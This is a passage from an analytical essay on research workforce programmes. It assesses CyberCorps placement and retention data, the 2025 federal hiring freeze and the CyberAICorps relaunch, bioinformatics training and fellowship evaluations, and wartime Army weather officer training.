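Some researchers have no doctorate, so scholars' employers are also relevant. About 10 percent of those placed went to the Department of Energy's laboratories, and another 6 percent went to three large research centres attached to Johns Hopkins, MIT and Carnegie Mellon. The share doing research could be lower than 16 percent, because these places do a lot of research but also employ people to run and protect computer systems. It could also be higher, because the NSA employs researchers too. Scholars' job titles include "Research Scientist"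 and "Cyber Operations Researcher", but NSF doesn't give the number of people with each title.

By NSF's count, only 16 of the 4,724 scholars placed, or 0.3 percent, went straight into faculty jobs, although the rules allowed up to 10 percent. The field needs faculty to train new researchers. A graduate who protects the Navy's networks may be doing exactly what Congress paid for, but is unlikely to supervise doctoral students.

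Some alumni became researchers later, so a count of degrees at graduation will miss some researchers. Josiah Dykstra earned a master's degree through the programme in 2004 and a doctorate in 2013, and has written a book on using the scientific method in cybersecurity. Sagar Samtani became an assistant professor at Indiana University and studies AI for cybersecurity. Both are among the ten alumni in the CyberCorps Hall of Fame, which celebrates successes, so their careers don't indicate how often alumni become researchers.

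*The Core of Federal Cyber Talent*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), notes that people with doctorates make up less than 2 percent of the federal cyber workforce, and that nobody knows how many more the government wants. If it wants few, funding more doctoral students through CyberCorps would use up places in a programme that already produces a limited number of graduates, but if it wants many, CyberCorps is missing an opportunity to train them.

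CSET's argument makes sense for a programme meant to staff the government, and CyberCorps already has a higher share of doctorates than the workforce it supplies. But the government's demand for doctorates is a poor guide to how many researchers the field needs, because universities and companies also employ security researchers, and the professors among them train the field's other workers. A funder building a research field would have to count those jobs too, and most of them don't satisfy CyberCorps's service obligation.

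### Did the scholarship make the difference?

The Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which helps run CyberCorps, completed a five-year evaluation of the programme in 2025. The evaluators used surveys, interviews, focus groups and university visits. They had no comparison group of similar students without the scholarship, so they could not estimate how many scholars would have gone into government cybersecurity anyway.

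Seventy-two percent of supervisors considered CyberCorps graduates better than other graduates in similar jobs, and 70 percent considered the interns better than comparable interns. But universities select scholars competitively, which could explain the ratings. The supervisors also knew who the scholars were, which may have influenced their answers. And they couldn't tell where the scholars would be working without the scholarship.

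Students' accounts suggest that the programme changed some careers. In CyberScoop's *Cyber scholarship-for-service students say government has pulled rug on them*, some scholars said they had already wanted to work for the government, while others had never considered it and joined the programme to pay for their education. These were a few unhappy students speaking to a reporter, and people are poor judges of what they would otherwise have done. Still, the share who would have joined the government anyway is unlikely to be close to zero or 100 percent.

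The cost of each additional government employee depends heavily on how many recipients would have worked for the government anyway. The $621 million that NSF had reported by 2022 comes to about $132,000 per recipient. If 88 percent of recipients take a qualifying job, each placement costs about $150,000. If half of those people would have worked for the government anyway, each additional employee costs about $300,000, before allowing for displacement. The cost per additional researcher would be many times higher, but that would be an unfair measure because producing researchers was not the programme's main purpose.

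### How long do they stay?

In 2022, GAO found that NSF and OPM fully met 13 of the 19 legal requirements it examined and partly met the other six. One of the six requires scholars to prove every year that they are still in a qualifying job, but OPM was collecting that proof only at the beginning and end of their service. OPM relied on surveys to find out how long people stayed, and only 32 to 50 percent of recipients answered them.

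OPM has since changed its online system to collect this information directly, but the system was not ready for the 2025 report, so NSF used surveys again. One covered people who had finished their service within the past year, and the other those who had finished one to eight years earlier.

NSF's table for the first group gives a total of 187 people, but the rows add up to 184. It also lists seven people as 38.0 percent and one person as 5.0 percent, when the correct figures are 3.8 and 0.5 percent. The table below gives recalculated figures for both groups.

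| Time in first job | Finished service in past year (184 people) | Finished 1 to 8 years earlier (440 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1 year | 10.3% | 5.7% |
| 1 to 2 years | 27.7% | 20.5% |
| 2 to 3 years | 39.7% | 22.3% |
| 3 to 4 years | 17.9% | 19.5% |
| 4 to 5 years | 3.8% | 17.0% |
| 5 years or more | 0.5% | 15.0% |

The first group shows little about retention because its members had only just finished their obligation. Most could not yet have been in a job for four or five years.

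The second group is more useful. About 52 percent of its members had stayed in their first job for at least three years, the longest obligation the scholarship can impose. Retention in government was probably higher, because NSF counts moving to a different position with the same employer as leaving the job.

However, the people who answered may not be typical. If 40 percent of the second group replied, about the middle of the range of response rates GAO found in earlier surveys, the true share who stayed for three years could be anywhere from 21 to 81 percent. Even someone who stays in a government security job for a decade may not have done any research.

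NSF's reviewers judge proposals from universities, so an evaluator could estimate the programme's effect properly by comparing cybersecurity students at universities that narrowly won a grant with those at universities that narrowly missed one. This would show whether the scholarship led more of a university's students into government or research, but not who else might have filled the jobs.

NSF made another comparison possible when it stopped new enrolments in autumn 2025. Only 64 students joined that year, down from 477 the year before. If universities kept the names of the students they would have chosen, someone could find out where they went instead and how many later did research. These students would face an unusually bad market for government jobs, but the comparison might still be informative.

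### When the government stopped hiring

In 2025 the Trump administration froze much federal hiring and began to shrink the workforce. Defense One's *CyberCorps talent pipeline buckles under Trump hiring freezes* reported that NASA, the Department of Health and Human Services and the Defense Contract Management Agency cancelled scholars' job offers, starting as early as February. Mentors who had been helping some scholars towards a permanent job also left or were dismissed.

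The job market showed signs of tightening even before the new administration took office. At the programme's job fair in January 2024, 835 students met 426 representatives of government agencies and other employers. A year later there were 946 students but only 338 representatives, so the number of students per representative rose from 2.0 to 2.8. The number of people on scholarship at some point in the year reached 1,318 in 2024, the highest since at least 2016. As in physics around 1970, a very large group of students was approaching the job market as demand fell.

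By October 2025, 410 graduates were looking for a qualifying job and 621 students had not yet graduated, so more than 1,000 people depended on the government to start hiring again. One student at Indiana University expected to owe $150,000 for the scholarship, on top of more than $100,000 in earlier debts. OPM told scholars to "get creative" in their search and consider state and local governments, but those jobs were also scarce.

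Scholars tried to help each other by sharing any suitable vacancy they found. According to the Indiana student, they would then all apply for it. Hundreds of scholars were competing for a few posts, so almost every scholar who was hired probably took a post that another scholar would otherwise have filled.

Yet there was still plenty of cybersecurity work outside government. CyberScoop cites an estimate of 500,000 unfilled cybersecurity jobs in the United States, though this may exaggerate the number of openings for new graduates, and private employers had plenty of other applicants. Scholars who took a private job would still have owed the government either service or repayment. The obligation was meant to keep people in public service, but in 2025 it discouraged some scholars from using their training at all.

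The damage may outlast the hiring freeze. A former White House official warned in the Defense One article that professors may become reluctant to nominate students if they see a high risk of a bad outcome. Several scholars told CyberScoop that they regretted joining. A service obligation only works if students trust the government to provide jobs, and other new fields that rely on a single employer would run the same risk.

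As a side effect, some scholars did more research. In summer 2025, 76 scholars at 27 universities took part in a paid research programme that Auburn University and the University of Florida had organised for students who needed internships. One scholar got permission to do research at a university instead of government service. Others considered a doctorate, which would postpone their service obligation but not cancel it. If some of them stay in research, CyberCorps may have produced a few researchers because its main route into government failed.

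### The relaunch

OPM and NSF planned to give scholars more time to find jobs. In CyberScoop's *OPM plans to give CyberCorps members more time to find jobs*, an OPM spokesperson said in November 2025 that nobody had yet been sent to repayment, and promised a "mass deferment" once a government shutdown ended. One scholar thought the plan seemed "performative" until it was in writing. An organiser appreciated the response but said deferments would do little to help, because the main obstacle was the government's opposition to hiring.

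The following month, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect federal networks, invited CyberCorps students to apply for 100 paid internships in summer 2026, according to Route Fifty's *CISA opens 100 applications for CyberCorps students* (2025). CISA cancelled the internships in April 2026 because its parent department had run out of funding, according to CyberScoop's *CISA cancels summer internships for cyber scholarship students amid DHS funding lapse*.

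NSF lifted the pause on new enrolments in January 2026 and relaunched the programme in February as CyberAICorps. The new version covers the use of AI in cybersecurity and the security of AI systems. NSF offers up to $2.5 million for a scholarship project and up to $500,000 for a project to improve teaching, and plans to fund as many as 25 projects a year. It had paid for some courses on AI before the relaunch, including one on AI alignment.

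In May 2026, OPM and NSF emailed universities that still had money from the old programme to say that every new scholar would need a plan for learning about AI and cybersecurity together, according to Nextgov/FCW's *US imposes AI skills requirement on CyberCorps pipeline* (2026). In the email, which CyberScoop also obtained, the agencies predicted that students who enrolled then would be unemployable in two or three years without a strong background in AI.

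That prediction may well be right, given how quickly AI is changing security work. But it concerns what employers will want in 2028 or 2029, and the government that made it had failed to foresee its own hiring freeze. Better AI training also can't help scholars get government jobs if there are none available.

In July 2026, NSF announced the first awards under the new name, to 14 universities. Most of the projects aim to supply government staff, and several have "workforce" in their titles. Vanderbilt University's project is called a research and training programme. NSF says the funded projects will include research supervised by professors. It will take several years to see whether more of these students become researchers than before.

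The government has started to recruit again, and it does not seem to lack applicants. In July 2026 the Pentagon closed applications for its cyber apprenticeships early, after more than 15,000 people applied (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon closes cyber apprenticeship applications early after receiving over 15,000*). Many of these applicants probably had less training than a CyberCorps graduate, but judging by their number, there now seem to be fewer posts than people who want them.

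CISA had about 250 prospective hires waiting for clearance in September (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA has roughly 250 prospective hires awaiting clearance, agency chief says*). Its acting director said the agency was rebuilding after the previous year's cuts and giving priority to operational teams and regional staff. That is more encouraging for CyberCorps graduates who want to defend networks than for those who want to do research.

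### Where did the researchers come from?

If CyberCorps produces about 15 people with doctorates a year, most academic security researchers must have trained in some other way. They most likely did ordinary doctorates in computer science and neighbouring subjects, with research grants providing much of the money. NSF has a large grant programme for security research, Secure and Trustworthy Cyberspace, and professors can use part of a grant to employ doctoral students, as in postwar physics.

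Grants may also be effective at moving people into a new field. A computer science student who might have worked on databases could choose security because a professor has money for it. The fellowship studies could not detect such a change, but an evaluator could look for it by comparing what students were publishing on ten years after their professors narrowly won or narrowly missed a grant.

Britain created doctoral centres for cybersecurity. From 2013, Oxford and Royal Holloway, University of London, admitted groups of students who took courses together for the first year and then worked on individual research projects. Everyone who finishes such a programme has done several years of research, so the number of graduates is a better measure of the supply of researchers than CyberCorps's placement rate. But it doesn't measure how many graduates would have done a doctorate in security anyway,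 or how many stayed in research.

A doctoral centre probably adds most when it attracts people from other subjects, such as mathematicians or social scientists who would not otherwise have found a supervisor in security. An evaluator could test this by checking how many rejected applicants went back to their old subjects.

Through its Centers of Academic Excellence programme, the NSA recognises colleges and universities that meet standards it sets with CISA for teaching cybersecurity. It awards separate designations for cyber defence, cyber operations and research. Students and employers can use the designations to see which courses to trust, and colleges have a reason to improve their teaching. NSF credits a mentoring scheme based at Whatcom Community College in Washington state with a dramatic increase in the number of community colleges that have earned a designation.

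More designated colleges probably means more cybersecurity courses, but not necessarily more researchers. A university must already have an active group of security researchers to earn the research designation, so the designation can't explain all of its later doctorates. A fair test would compare the university's output before and after designation with that of similar universities that never applied.

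Training teachers may have a wider effect. The national centre that grew out of the Whatcom project has offered 163 training opportunities to 2,381 college teachers. It also supports a cybersecurity version of an advanced high school computing course, which almost 10,000 students took between 2021 and 2025. The share of those students who become researchers because of the course could easily be close to zero. If it were 1 percent, which is an invented figure, that would be about 100 people, more than the number of CyberCorps doctorates in six years.

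Competitions and camps both reach people of school age. CyberPatriot, a national competition that began in 2009, has teams of pupils find and fix security weaknesses in simulated computer systems. GenCyber, which NSF and the NSA started in 2014, paid for free summer camps for pupils and their teachers. In 2024 it funded 106 camps, which served about 1,900 people. The government suspended the programme in 2025.

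One advantage of these programmes over scholarships is that they can reach people before they have chosen a subject. Few 15-year-olds have decided to become security researchers, so a programme has more room to change what they do. But a teenager who enters a hacking competition for fun is probably already interested in computers, and would need about a decade of further education before doing independent research. A survey at the end of a camp can show that pupils enjoyed it and want to learn more, but not whether they will go on to a career in the field.

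NSF's latest report has data on jobs and some on retention for CyberCorps, but only attendance for GenCyber. Finding out more would not be expensive. A camp with too many suitable applicants could choose among them by lottery, then check a few years later how many of those admitted and those turned away were studying computing. This would show whether the camp had changed what they chose to study, though not how many became researchers.

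## How did bioinformatics get its researchers?

CyberCorps paid for students still taking their degrees. In bioinformatics, funders could also recruit physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists, who already had half the skills the field needed. Funders paid some of these scientists to learn biology, and paid universities to train new students in both sets of skills. Alumni of these programmes did well, but evaluators seldom compared them with anyone else. Many of the field's early researchers seem to have moved into it without any special award.

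### More data than people to analyse it

Drug companies wanted to use genome data to find new medicines, so in the 1990s they competed for the few people who could analyse it. The economists Paula Stephan and Grant Black measured the shortage by counting job adverts in the journal *Science*. Their paper *Bioinformatics* reports 209 advertised positions in 1996 and 354 in 1997. About 63 percent of the advertisers were companies.

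In 1999 Stephan and Black also surveyed the 21 American training programmes they had identified. The 16 that supplied data had about 169 students and postdocs between them, and had sent only 53 people into jobs over the previous year. They concluded that most of the advertised jobs either stayed empty or went to people from outside the programmes. The head of computational biology at the drug company Merck, for example, was a physicist.

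Pay in bioinformatics was high. Stephan and Black learned the starting salaries of eight new doctoral graduates, seven of whom earned over $70,000. In 1995, recent doctoral graduates in the life sciences earned a median of about $30,000, largely because most were postdocs.

Companies also hired the people who taught the subject. In 1995 SmithKline Beecham recruited David Searls from the University of Pennsylvania, and soon afterwards Randall Smith from Baylor College of Medicine. Searls's former colleagues had to cover his work, and Baylor's programme reportedly ran into difficulties. When researchers are scarce, company hiring can therefore leave a field less able to train new ones.

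Universities were slow to respond. The United States had nine doctoral programmes in computational biology, compared with about 194 in biochemistry and molecular biology. Stephan and Black's main explanation is that biology professors take on doctoral students when they win research grants, regardless of the students' job prospects. NIH was supporting more than 25,000 research grants a year, but only 96 of its R01 grants had "computational" and "biology" among their key words.

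Foundations and agencies had mostly funded bioinformatics training programmes rather than research grants. But a new training programme needed several departments to cooperate, while a professor could win a research grant alone. Stephan and Black therefore recommended more research grants in bioinformatics. Such grants had paid for the training of most postwar physicists.

### How long the shortage lasted

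Many people expected the shortage to continue. Websites and magazines repeated a forecast, attributed to NSF, that the United States would have 20,000 bioinformatics jobs to fill by 2005. In the US Commerce Department report *Digital Economy 2003*, Ingram and Gill (2003) also expected more jobs combining the skills of life scientists and computer scientists.

Black and Stephan repeated their survey in *Bioinformatics* (2004) and found 74 training programmes, up from 21. The programmes that replied had 881 students, up from 169, and the true total was higher because about 40 percent did not reply. But the job market had already weakened by then. *Science* carried fewer bioinformatics job adverts in 2003 than in 1997, and the field's large pay advantage had almost disappeared. Many of the remaining industry jobs required experience that new graduates lacked.

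Adverts in one journal are an imperfect measure, especially since many employers were starting to recruit online, but adverts on a specialist website also fell between 2002 and 2003, and interviews at seven companies suggested a similar decline. Black and Stephan did not count all the jobs in the field, but their figures make it hard to believe that employers had 20,000 to fill two years later.

The shortage of the late 1990s was real, but it lasted about as long as it takes to train a researcher. A student who started a doctorate in 1997, when job adverts were multiplying, would have finished around 2003. This looks like the cobweb cycle in engineering, although the biotechnology industry was also in a slump. By then the strongest demand came from universities, partly because they needed staff for the new bioinformatics programmes. As in physics in the 1960s, that demand could last only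 while the number of programmes kept growing.

### Paying scientists to change field

From 1995, the Sloan Foundation, a private funder of science, and the US Department of Energy offered postdoctoral fellowships to people who wanted to move into computational molecular biology. Human Genome News' *Funding Opportunities* (1996) advertised ten of them, each for two years of intensive research in a molecular biology laboratory. The funders hoped to attract physicists, mathematicians, chemists, engineers and computer scientists, according to IUCr's *Catalyzing career transitions to computational molecular biology*.

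The scheme made at most ten awards a year, so it can't have supported more than about 70 people by 2001. Human Genome News' *Winners of Sloan Postdoctoral Fellowships Announced* (2001) lists only six winners for that year, three of whom already had doctorates in biological subjects. No one appears to have published an evaluation of what the fellows did afterwards.

Sloan also ran a fellowship for young faculty in the field. The Sloan Foundation's *The Conclusion of the Sloan Research Fellowships in Computational & Evolutionary Molecular Biology* (2020) says, "By all measures, we have succeeded", and names four distinguished members of the first cohort. It gives no figures for the other fellows or for unsuccessful applicants.

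The National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), a part of NIH, also had a conversion award, which began in 1991 and paid for mathematicians, physicists, engineers and others to work under a genome researcher. In the late 1990s, NHGRI staff interviewed about 15 scientists for *Computational and Mathematical Biology Applications to Genomics and Genetics Research*. Most had never heard of the award, which went to only three or four people a year.

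The Burroughs Wellcome Fund, a private foundation that supports biomedical science, worked on a larger scale. Between 1996 and 2000, it chose ten university programmes to teach biology to people from the physical and mathematical sciences. Each programme needed one director from biology and another from physics, mathematics, chemistry or engineering. The stipends did not tie trainees to a single department, and the Fund encouraged them to have two mentors.

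These awards paid for doctoral students as well as postdocs, so they both converted existing researchers and trained new ones. In *Early Career Outcomes* (2020), Sung, Sankaran and colleagues counted 391 trainees and, in 2007 and 2008, asked those they could contact for a CV. About 60 percent replied. Of the 152 who had finished a doctorate, 62 percent had studied a physical or mathematical subject, 26 percent an interdisciplinary subject such as biophysics, and 12 percent biology or biochemistry.

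By 2007, 92 of the 152 had permanent jobs. Seventy-five of these jobs were in universities, including 60 on the tenure track. To see whether the academics had stayed in the field, a biologist judged the titles of the five latest papers by each of 70 of them. Fifty-four had at least three papers that combined biology with another science. That retention rate is high, but the test covered only people with university jobs, and those who had left research may have been less likely to send in a CV.

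The CVs also show that researchers commonly waited more than four years after their doctorates for a permanent job. Of the 50 respondents who had finished by 2000, 49 had one in 2007, compared with 29 of the 48 who finished between 2001 and 2003.

Sung and colleagues report that the later graduates were more likely to get a permanent job without doing a postdoc first. Among those with permanent jobs, 8 of the 29 who finished in 2001 to 2003 had skipped the postdoc, compared with 1 of the 18 who finished before 1998. But these figures leave out people who were still postdocs in 2007, most of whom had graduated recently. Including them lowers the shares to 17 and 5 percent, which roughly halves the difference.

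Sung and colleagues had no comparison group, and they describe their results as a baseline. The Fund received 108 applications for its first four awards, according to Rockefeller University's *$2.5 Million Grant Supports Training at Biology's Interface with Chemistry and Physics*. An evaluator could still use the universities that narrowly missed out as a comparison group, and count how many physicists and mathematicians moved into biology there.

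The Burroughs Wellcome Fund later switched to awards for individuals. Its Career Awards at the Scientific Interface support postdocs with a background in the physical, mathematical or computational sciences as they become faculty. Each award is now worth $560,000 over five years, according to the Fund's *Career Awards at the Scientific Interface*.

Sekhon, Scott and colleagues, in *Retrospective Analysis of the Effects of BWF Interdisciplinary Postdoctoral to Faculty Transition*, compared winners of this award with finalists who failed at the interview, applicants who failed earlier, and holders of a similar NIH award. The winners later won federal grants at a higher rate than any of these groups and received more grant money overall.

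The comparison with finalists is the most informative of these, because the same panel had interviewed both groups. But the panel was trying to pick the best candidates, and winning an early award can make later ones more likely, as the Dutch study of grant competitions found. The applicants were also already doing postdoctoral research in biology, so the study doesn't show that the award converted anyone, only that converts who won it did well.

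### Who could convert

Stephan and Black doubted that conversion could end the shortage. Computer scientists had little reason to retrain as biologists, because those with recent doctorates earned a median of $54,000 in 1995, well above what a postdoc paid. NIH's training grants made this worse by paying postdocs between about $20,000 and $32,000 a year, when computer scientists and mathematicians with little experience could get $35,000 to $42,000 as postdocs elsewhere, according to NHGRI.

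Biologists had more reason to move into bioinformatics but often lacked the mathematics. The University of Pennsylvania received over 200 applications for two postdoctoral places in computational biology, and the programme's director thought fewer than a handful of applicants were qualified. On the quantitative section of the standard American graduate admissions test, 21 percent of people planning to study biology scored over 700, compared with 52 percent of those planning to study computer science.

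A short course could probably teach a biologist to use existing software, but is unlikely to make up for years of missing mathematics. Many of the scientists NHGRI interviewed thought it was better to start with people who had studied mathematics or computer science, because a strong mathematical foundation is hard to acquire late. Others disagreed with good reason, since many of the field's leaders at the time had doctorates in biology and had learned computing afterwards.

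### IGERT and its comparison group

The best evidence on training new students comes from NSF's Integrative Graduate Education and Research Traineeship (IGERT). From 1998, NSF gave universities grants to set up interdisciplinary doctoral programmes. Trainees received a stipend and completed courses, laboratory rotations or internships on top of their home department's requirements. By 2007, IGERT had supported more than 4,000 students, of whom over 800 had finished. It covered all of science and engineering, so its results are only indirect evidence about bioinformatics.

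The research company Abt Associates evaluated IGERT twice. For the first evaluation, in 2006, Abt surveyed students in IGERT departments and in the departments that IGERT department heads said they competed with for students. The National Science Foundation reports that IGERT students had more chances to work with other disciplines than the other students did, and learned their own subject in about the same depth. They were about as likely to have published a journal article in the previous two years (55 percent, compared with 53 percent of the other students).

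About 20 percent of IGERT students said they might not have gone to graduate school without the programme. *Impacts on Recruitment*, a chapter of the same National Science Foundation evaluation, uses this to suggest that IGERT could soon add about 100 American doctorates a year.

That estimate is probably much too high. These students said only that they *might* not have gone. In Abt's later survey, 12 percent of IGERT graduates said they would not have enrolled at their university without the programme. Most of them could have studied at another university, so the share who would have given up on a doctorate must be smaller.

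IGERT trainees scored lower on the quantitative, verbal and analytic sections of the admissions test than other American students in the competing departments. Their average quantitative score was 713, compared with 738 for the other students. But they were more interested in interdisciplinary work before they started. Forty-six percent had applied to other interdisciplinary programmes, while 30 percent of the other students had applied to any.

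The second evaluation, *Bridging Disciplinary Divides* (Carney and Neishi, 2010), surveyed people who had finished their doctorates. It matched IGERT graduates by citizenship and year of graduation with graduates of similar departments that had no IGERT programme. About 260 IGERT graduates and 436 others replied.

| | IGERT graduates | Comparison graduates |
|---|---|---|
| Interested in interdisciplinary study when applying | 85% | 75% |
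| Used at least two disciplines in their dissertation | 75% | 61% |
| Years taken to finish | 5.63 | 6.04 |
| Research is their main duty at work | 75% | 63% |
| Teaching or training is their main duty | 17% | 24% |
| Work on projects that integrate disciplines | 84% | 73% |
| Collaborate with people outside their discipline | 83% | 81% |

The 12-point difference in research jobs matters most for a field that needs researchers. It is also larger than one would expect, given that studies of NSF's ordinary graduate fellowship found little or no effect on whether people went into research.

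Some of the 12-point gap must come from selection, but the difference in stated interest explains little of it. If students interested in interdisciplinary work were 30 percentage points more likely to end up in research than other students, the 10-point gap in interest would account for only 3 of the 12 points. But the answers do not show how strong that interest was, or what professors saw in the students they chose. Response rates also differed, at 66 percent for IGERT graduates and 52 percent for the others. Carney and Neishi acknowledge the selection problem and call their findings exploratory.

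The shorter time to finish is weaker evidence. Abt's sample of IGERT graduates included only people who joined the programme between 1998 and 2003 and finished by the end of 2007. Someone who joined in 2001 and needed another seven years would be left out, but a slow student in a comparison department could have started in the early 1990s and still be counted. This could explain some or all of the five-month gap.

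IGERT doesn't seem to have prevented people from dropping out either. Carney and Neishi put its ten-year completion rate at 54 percent, just below the 55 to 64 percent that the Council of Graduate Schools found at a small sample of universities. Since IGERT was ten years old at the time, its rate can cover only the earliest trainees.

The graduates also decided for themselves what counted as a separate discipline. Abt Associates' *Proposed IGERT Study Summary* (2011) acknowledges that none of the earlier studies had examined how the programme defined interdisciplinary work. A chemist who uses statistics could count that as one discipline or two. People who had spent years in a programme that praised interdisciplinary work may have counted more disciplines than others would.

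### Three other training programmes

Since 1991, the Department of Energy's Computational Science Graduate Fellowship has funded doctoral students who use computing in science. It added 29 fellows in 2026, bringing the total of fellows and alumni to more than 725 (Department of Energy, 2026). The fellowship covers many sciences, so only some of these people work in biology.

The Krell Institute, which runs the fellowship, has commissioned several follow-up studies of its recipients from Westat, a research company. Its *2018 longitudinal study* (2018) describes one that used surveys, interviews and CVs from more than 400 fellows and alumni. The institute keeps good track of them, and an employment chart shown to ASCAC, a committee that advises the department on computing, covered 487 of 509 alumni. These records can show how many fellows stayed in computational science, but not how many would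 have stayed without the fellowship.

The National Library of Medicine, another part of NIH, gives universities grants to train people in biomedical informatics, which includes analysing medical records as well as genomes. Like other training grants, these are hard to evaluate because the universities choose the trainees.

NIH's Big Data to Knowledge programme came later, after its advisers had identified another shortage. According to UC San Diego's *Employment Prospects*, a working group found too few biomedical scientists with computing skills and called for more training across disciplines. The page is meant to recruit students, so it is probably optimistic about their prospects, but the working group's conclusion suggests that the weak job market of 2003 did not last either. Some students put off by that market would have finished their training just as NIH wanted more people with those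 skills.

### Which department would hire them?

People who worked in both biology and computing risked fitting into neither field. NHGRI's interviewees said that computer science and mathematics departments mostly valued theory, whereas biologists needed someone to apply existing ideas to their data. One student who had switched from biology to a doctorate in computer science could not decide between a thesis that would impress computer scientists and one that would be useful to biologists. Another researcher had doctorates in mathematics and electrical engineering and was doing excellent work on genomes, but it was unclear which department would give him a permanent post.

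Many interviewees also thought that NIH's review panels couldn't always judge work that crossed disciplines. They considered three-year grants too short, because researchers had only about two years to show results before applying again, and good postdocs were reluctant to join a project that might soon end.

The Burroughs Wellcome trainees found posts despite these obstacles. Sixty of the 92 with permanent jobs were on the tenure track, and 14 of them were already associate or full professors. Thirty-four of the 75 academics were leading or helping to lead an NIH grant. Most of those 34 were in departments outside biology, such as statistics, physics and mathematics, so many converts seem to have made their careers without a biology department's approval.

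The Fund's choice of universities probably helped. They included Caltech, Princeton and the University of Chicago, whose graduates have an advantage in any academic job market. Unlike IGERT, the Fund could also support people in the United States on temporary visas, who made up 43 percent of the respondents.

Only 7 of the 92 Burroughs Wellcome trainees had left for companies. Graduates of the early bioinformatics programmes were much more likely to do so. Of the 53 who took jobs in 1998 and 1999, Stephan and Black knew where 42 had gone, and 34 of those were in the private sector. The two groups are hard to compare, because nearly half of the 53 had only a master's degree, which seldom leads to a university career, and because demand from companies was highest in the late 1990s.

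NIH staff worried that scientists trained at public expense would leave for better-paid jobs in industry. Most interviewees did not share this worry, and they mentioned colleagues who had turned down such offers because they preferred academic freedom and wanted to teach. But the interviewees had stayed in universities themselves, so they may have underestimated how tempting the offers were.

### Converting people or training new ones

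Converting existing researchers was faster than training new ones. Sloan fellows started research in a biology laboratory immediately and finished the fellowship in two years, whereas IGERT graduates took 5.6 years to get their doctorates. The shortage began in the mid-1990s and ended by about 2003, so people who took the longer route could finish too late to help.

The conversion awards supported few people. The Sloan and NIH schemes together supported at most 14 people a year, while the Burroughs Wellcome programmes took on about 40 a year, including doctoral students. By 2003 the new degree programmes had at least 881 students. Conversion could probably have grown if the pay had been better, because the evidence suggests that low pay deterred computer scientists more than the difficulty of biology did.

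The two routes also drew different people. A mathematician who became a postdoc in biology had already finished a doctorate and often gave up better pay, so she was able and unusually keen. A new student had yet to show that she could do research. If converts published more or found better jobs than the new graduates, that would not show that conversion was the better training. No study seems to have compared similar people who took the two routes.

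It is also unclear how many people changed fields because of the awards. Stephan and Black's figures suggest that employers were already filling many jobs with people from other fields and offering high pay to attract them. A physicist who wanted to work on genomes in 1997 could join a drug company without a fellowship. The awards may have had more effect on where people worked. If they drew people to universities who would otherwise have joined companies, they helped the field train its next generation. The Burroughs Wellcome results fit this explanation, but they would look the same if the programmes had attracted people who already wanted to be professors.

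Many of the field's researchers eventually came from biology itself. When Sloan announced the end of its faculty fellowships in 2020, it explained that computing had become a normal part of training in molecular and evolutionary biology. The foundation had wanted biologists to take up computing, and by then it was hard to find good research in those subjects that did not use it.

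## How long does it take to get from first funding to working researchers?

In bioinformatics, students who started a doctorate at the height of the shortage finished after it had ended. Some earlier programmes were much faster. In 1941 the US Army had new weather officers on duty about a year after it decided to train them, and in the 1950s the Atomic Energy Commission trained people in radiation safety in twelve months. But these courses mainly taught people to apply existing knowledge, and there is little evidence that they led directly to independent research. American biomedical scientists typically win their first large grant in their early forties.

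### The stages of the lag

A funder has to set up a programme and recruit people before training can begin. Trainees then start to do useful work, some learn to lead their own research, and a few eventually train others. The lag is much shorter when measured from a trainee's arrival to their first useful work than from the funder's decision to the point where the trainee can lead research.

Setting up a programme and recruiting for it can take from a few months to a couple of years. The first class of the Epidemic Intelligence Service started about two years after Langmuir began looking for staff, and CyberCorps enrolled its first students the year after the White House set it up. The Army's weather course took less than three months to start, because universities already taught the subject.

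Training and useful work often overlap. Most of the officers who traced the contaminated polio vaccine in 1955 were in their first year of training. Independence is harder to date. A weather officer who runs a remote station alone is independent in one sense, but an independent researcher has to choose and lead their own research. Evaluators usually date that from a first permanent research job or a first major grant, which may come years after the scientist was ready for it.

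### Weather officers in under a year

In July 1940 a survey found only 377 qualified weather forecasters in the United States. The Weather Bureau employed 150 of them, the airlines 94 and the Army 62. According to *Weather Training in the AAF, 1937-1945* (Walters, 1952), the Army Air Corps was considering a plan to train 40 more. Its chief, General Arnold, thought that was far too few, and his staff raised the target to 150.

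The Army asked each of the five American universities that then taught meteorology how many students it could take. By early October, 116 cadets were studying there under some of the world's leading meteorologists. By the following June, 112 had finished, and after a month of military training they became officers. A second class started with 182 men and graduated in February 1942, six weeks early because the country was now at war.

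The Army wanted recruits who already knew some science. When such recruits became scarce, it first raised the age limit from 26 to 30, and later accepted people with only two years of college in science or engineering. It never dropped the calculus and physics requirement. About 30,000 people applied for the main course and its preparatory courses, and the Army took roughly a third.

The course originally lasted nine months. In autumn 1942 the Army wanted to cut it to seven, but Carl-Gustaf Rossby of the University of Chicago, who led the universities' joint committee, resisted, and they settled on 33 weeks. Cadets spent about six hours a day in class and four in supervised study, six days a week. That comes to nearly 2,000 hours, about what most people work in a year, so the course included more training than its length suggests.

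Graduates went straight to weather stations, where they prepared forecasts and briefed pilots. According to early reports from the field, some new officers could not explain a forecast so that a pilot understood it, and many knew too little about running a station. During 1943 the Army set up model weather stations at the universities, where cadets could practise.

In spring 1944, students and instructors at the five universities and the Army's own school took the test that the Army gave its working forecasters, predicting pressure, temperature, cloud height, visibility and rain or snow. At three of the six schools, they did better than the average weather station. This is a good result, since most of them had not finished the course, but the scores include the instructors' and some schools could not test everyone.

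The Army trained far more people than it needed. In autumn 1942 it expected to need 10,000 weather officers by early 1945. More than 5,000 cadets started the main course in 1943. The Army also opened preparatory courses, which lasted six months for students with some college mathematics and a year for school leavers. It cut its estimate in May 1943, but reports from the field later showed that even the lower number was more than twice what it needed.

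A school leaver who began preparing in February 1943 could not have become a weather officer before autumn 1944. The preparatory year had increased the time needed to produce an officer from about eight months to twenty, but the forecast of demand held for only about six months. Of the 606 students who finished the year-long preparatory course in March 1944, only 75 went into weather work, as observers rather than officers.

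Walters says many recruits found the weather so fascinating that they planned to make it their career. There seems to be no count of how many did, or how many became researchers. Some did become researchers, including Edward Lorenz, who later helped found chaos theory. He was studying mathematics at Harvard before he took the wartime course at MIT, and he finished his doctorate in meteorology in 1948, about six years after starting the course.

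### The Oak Ridge reactor school

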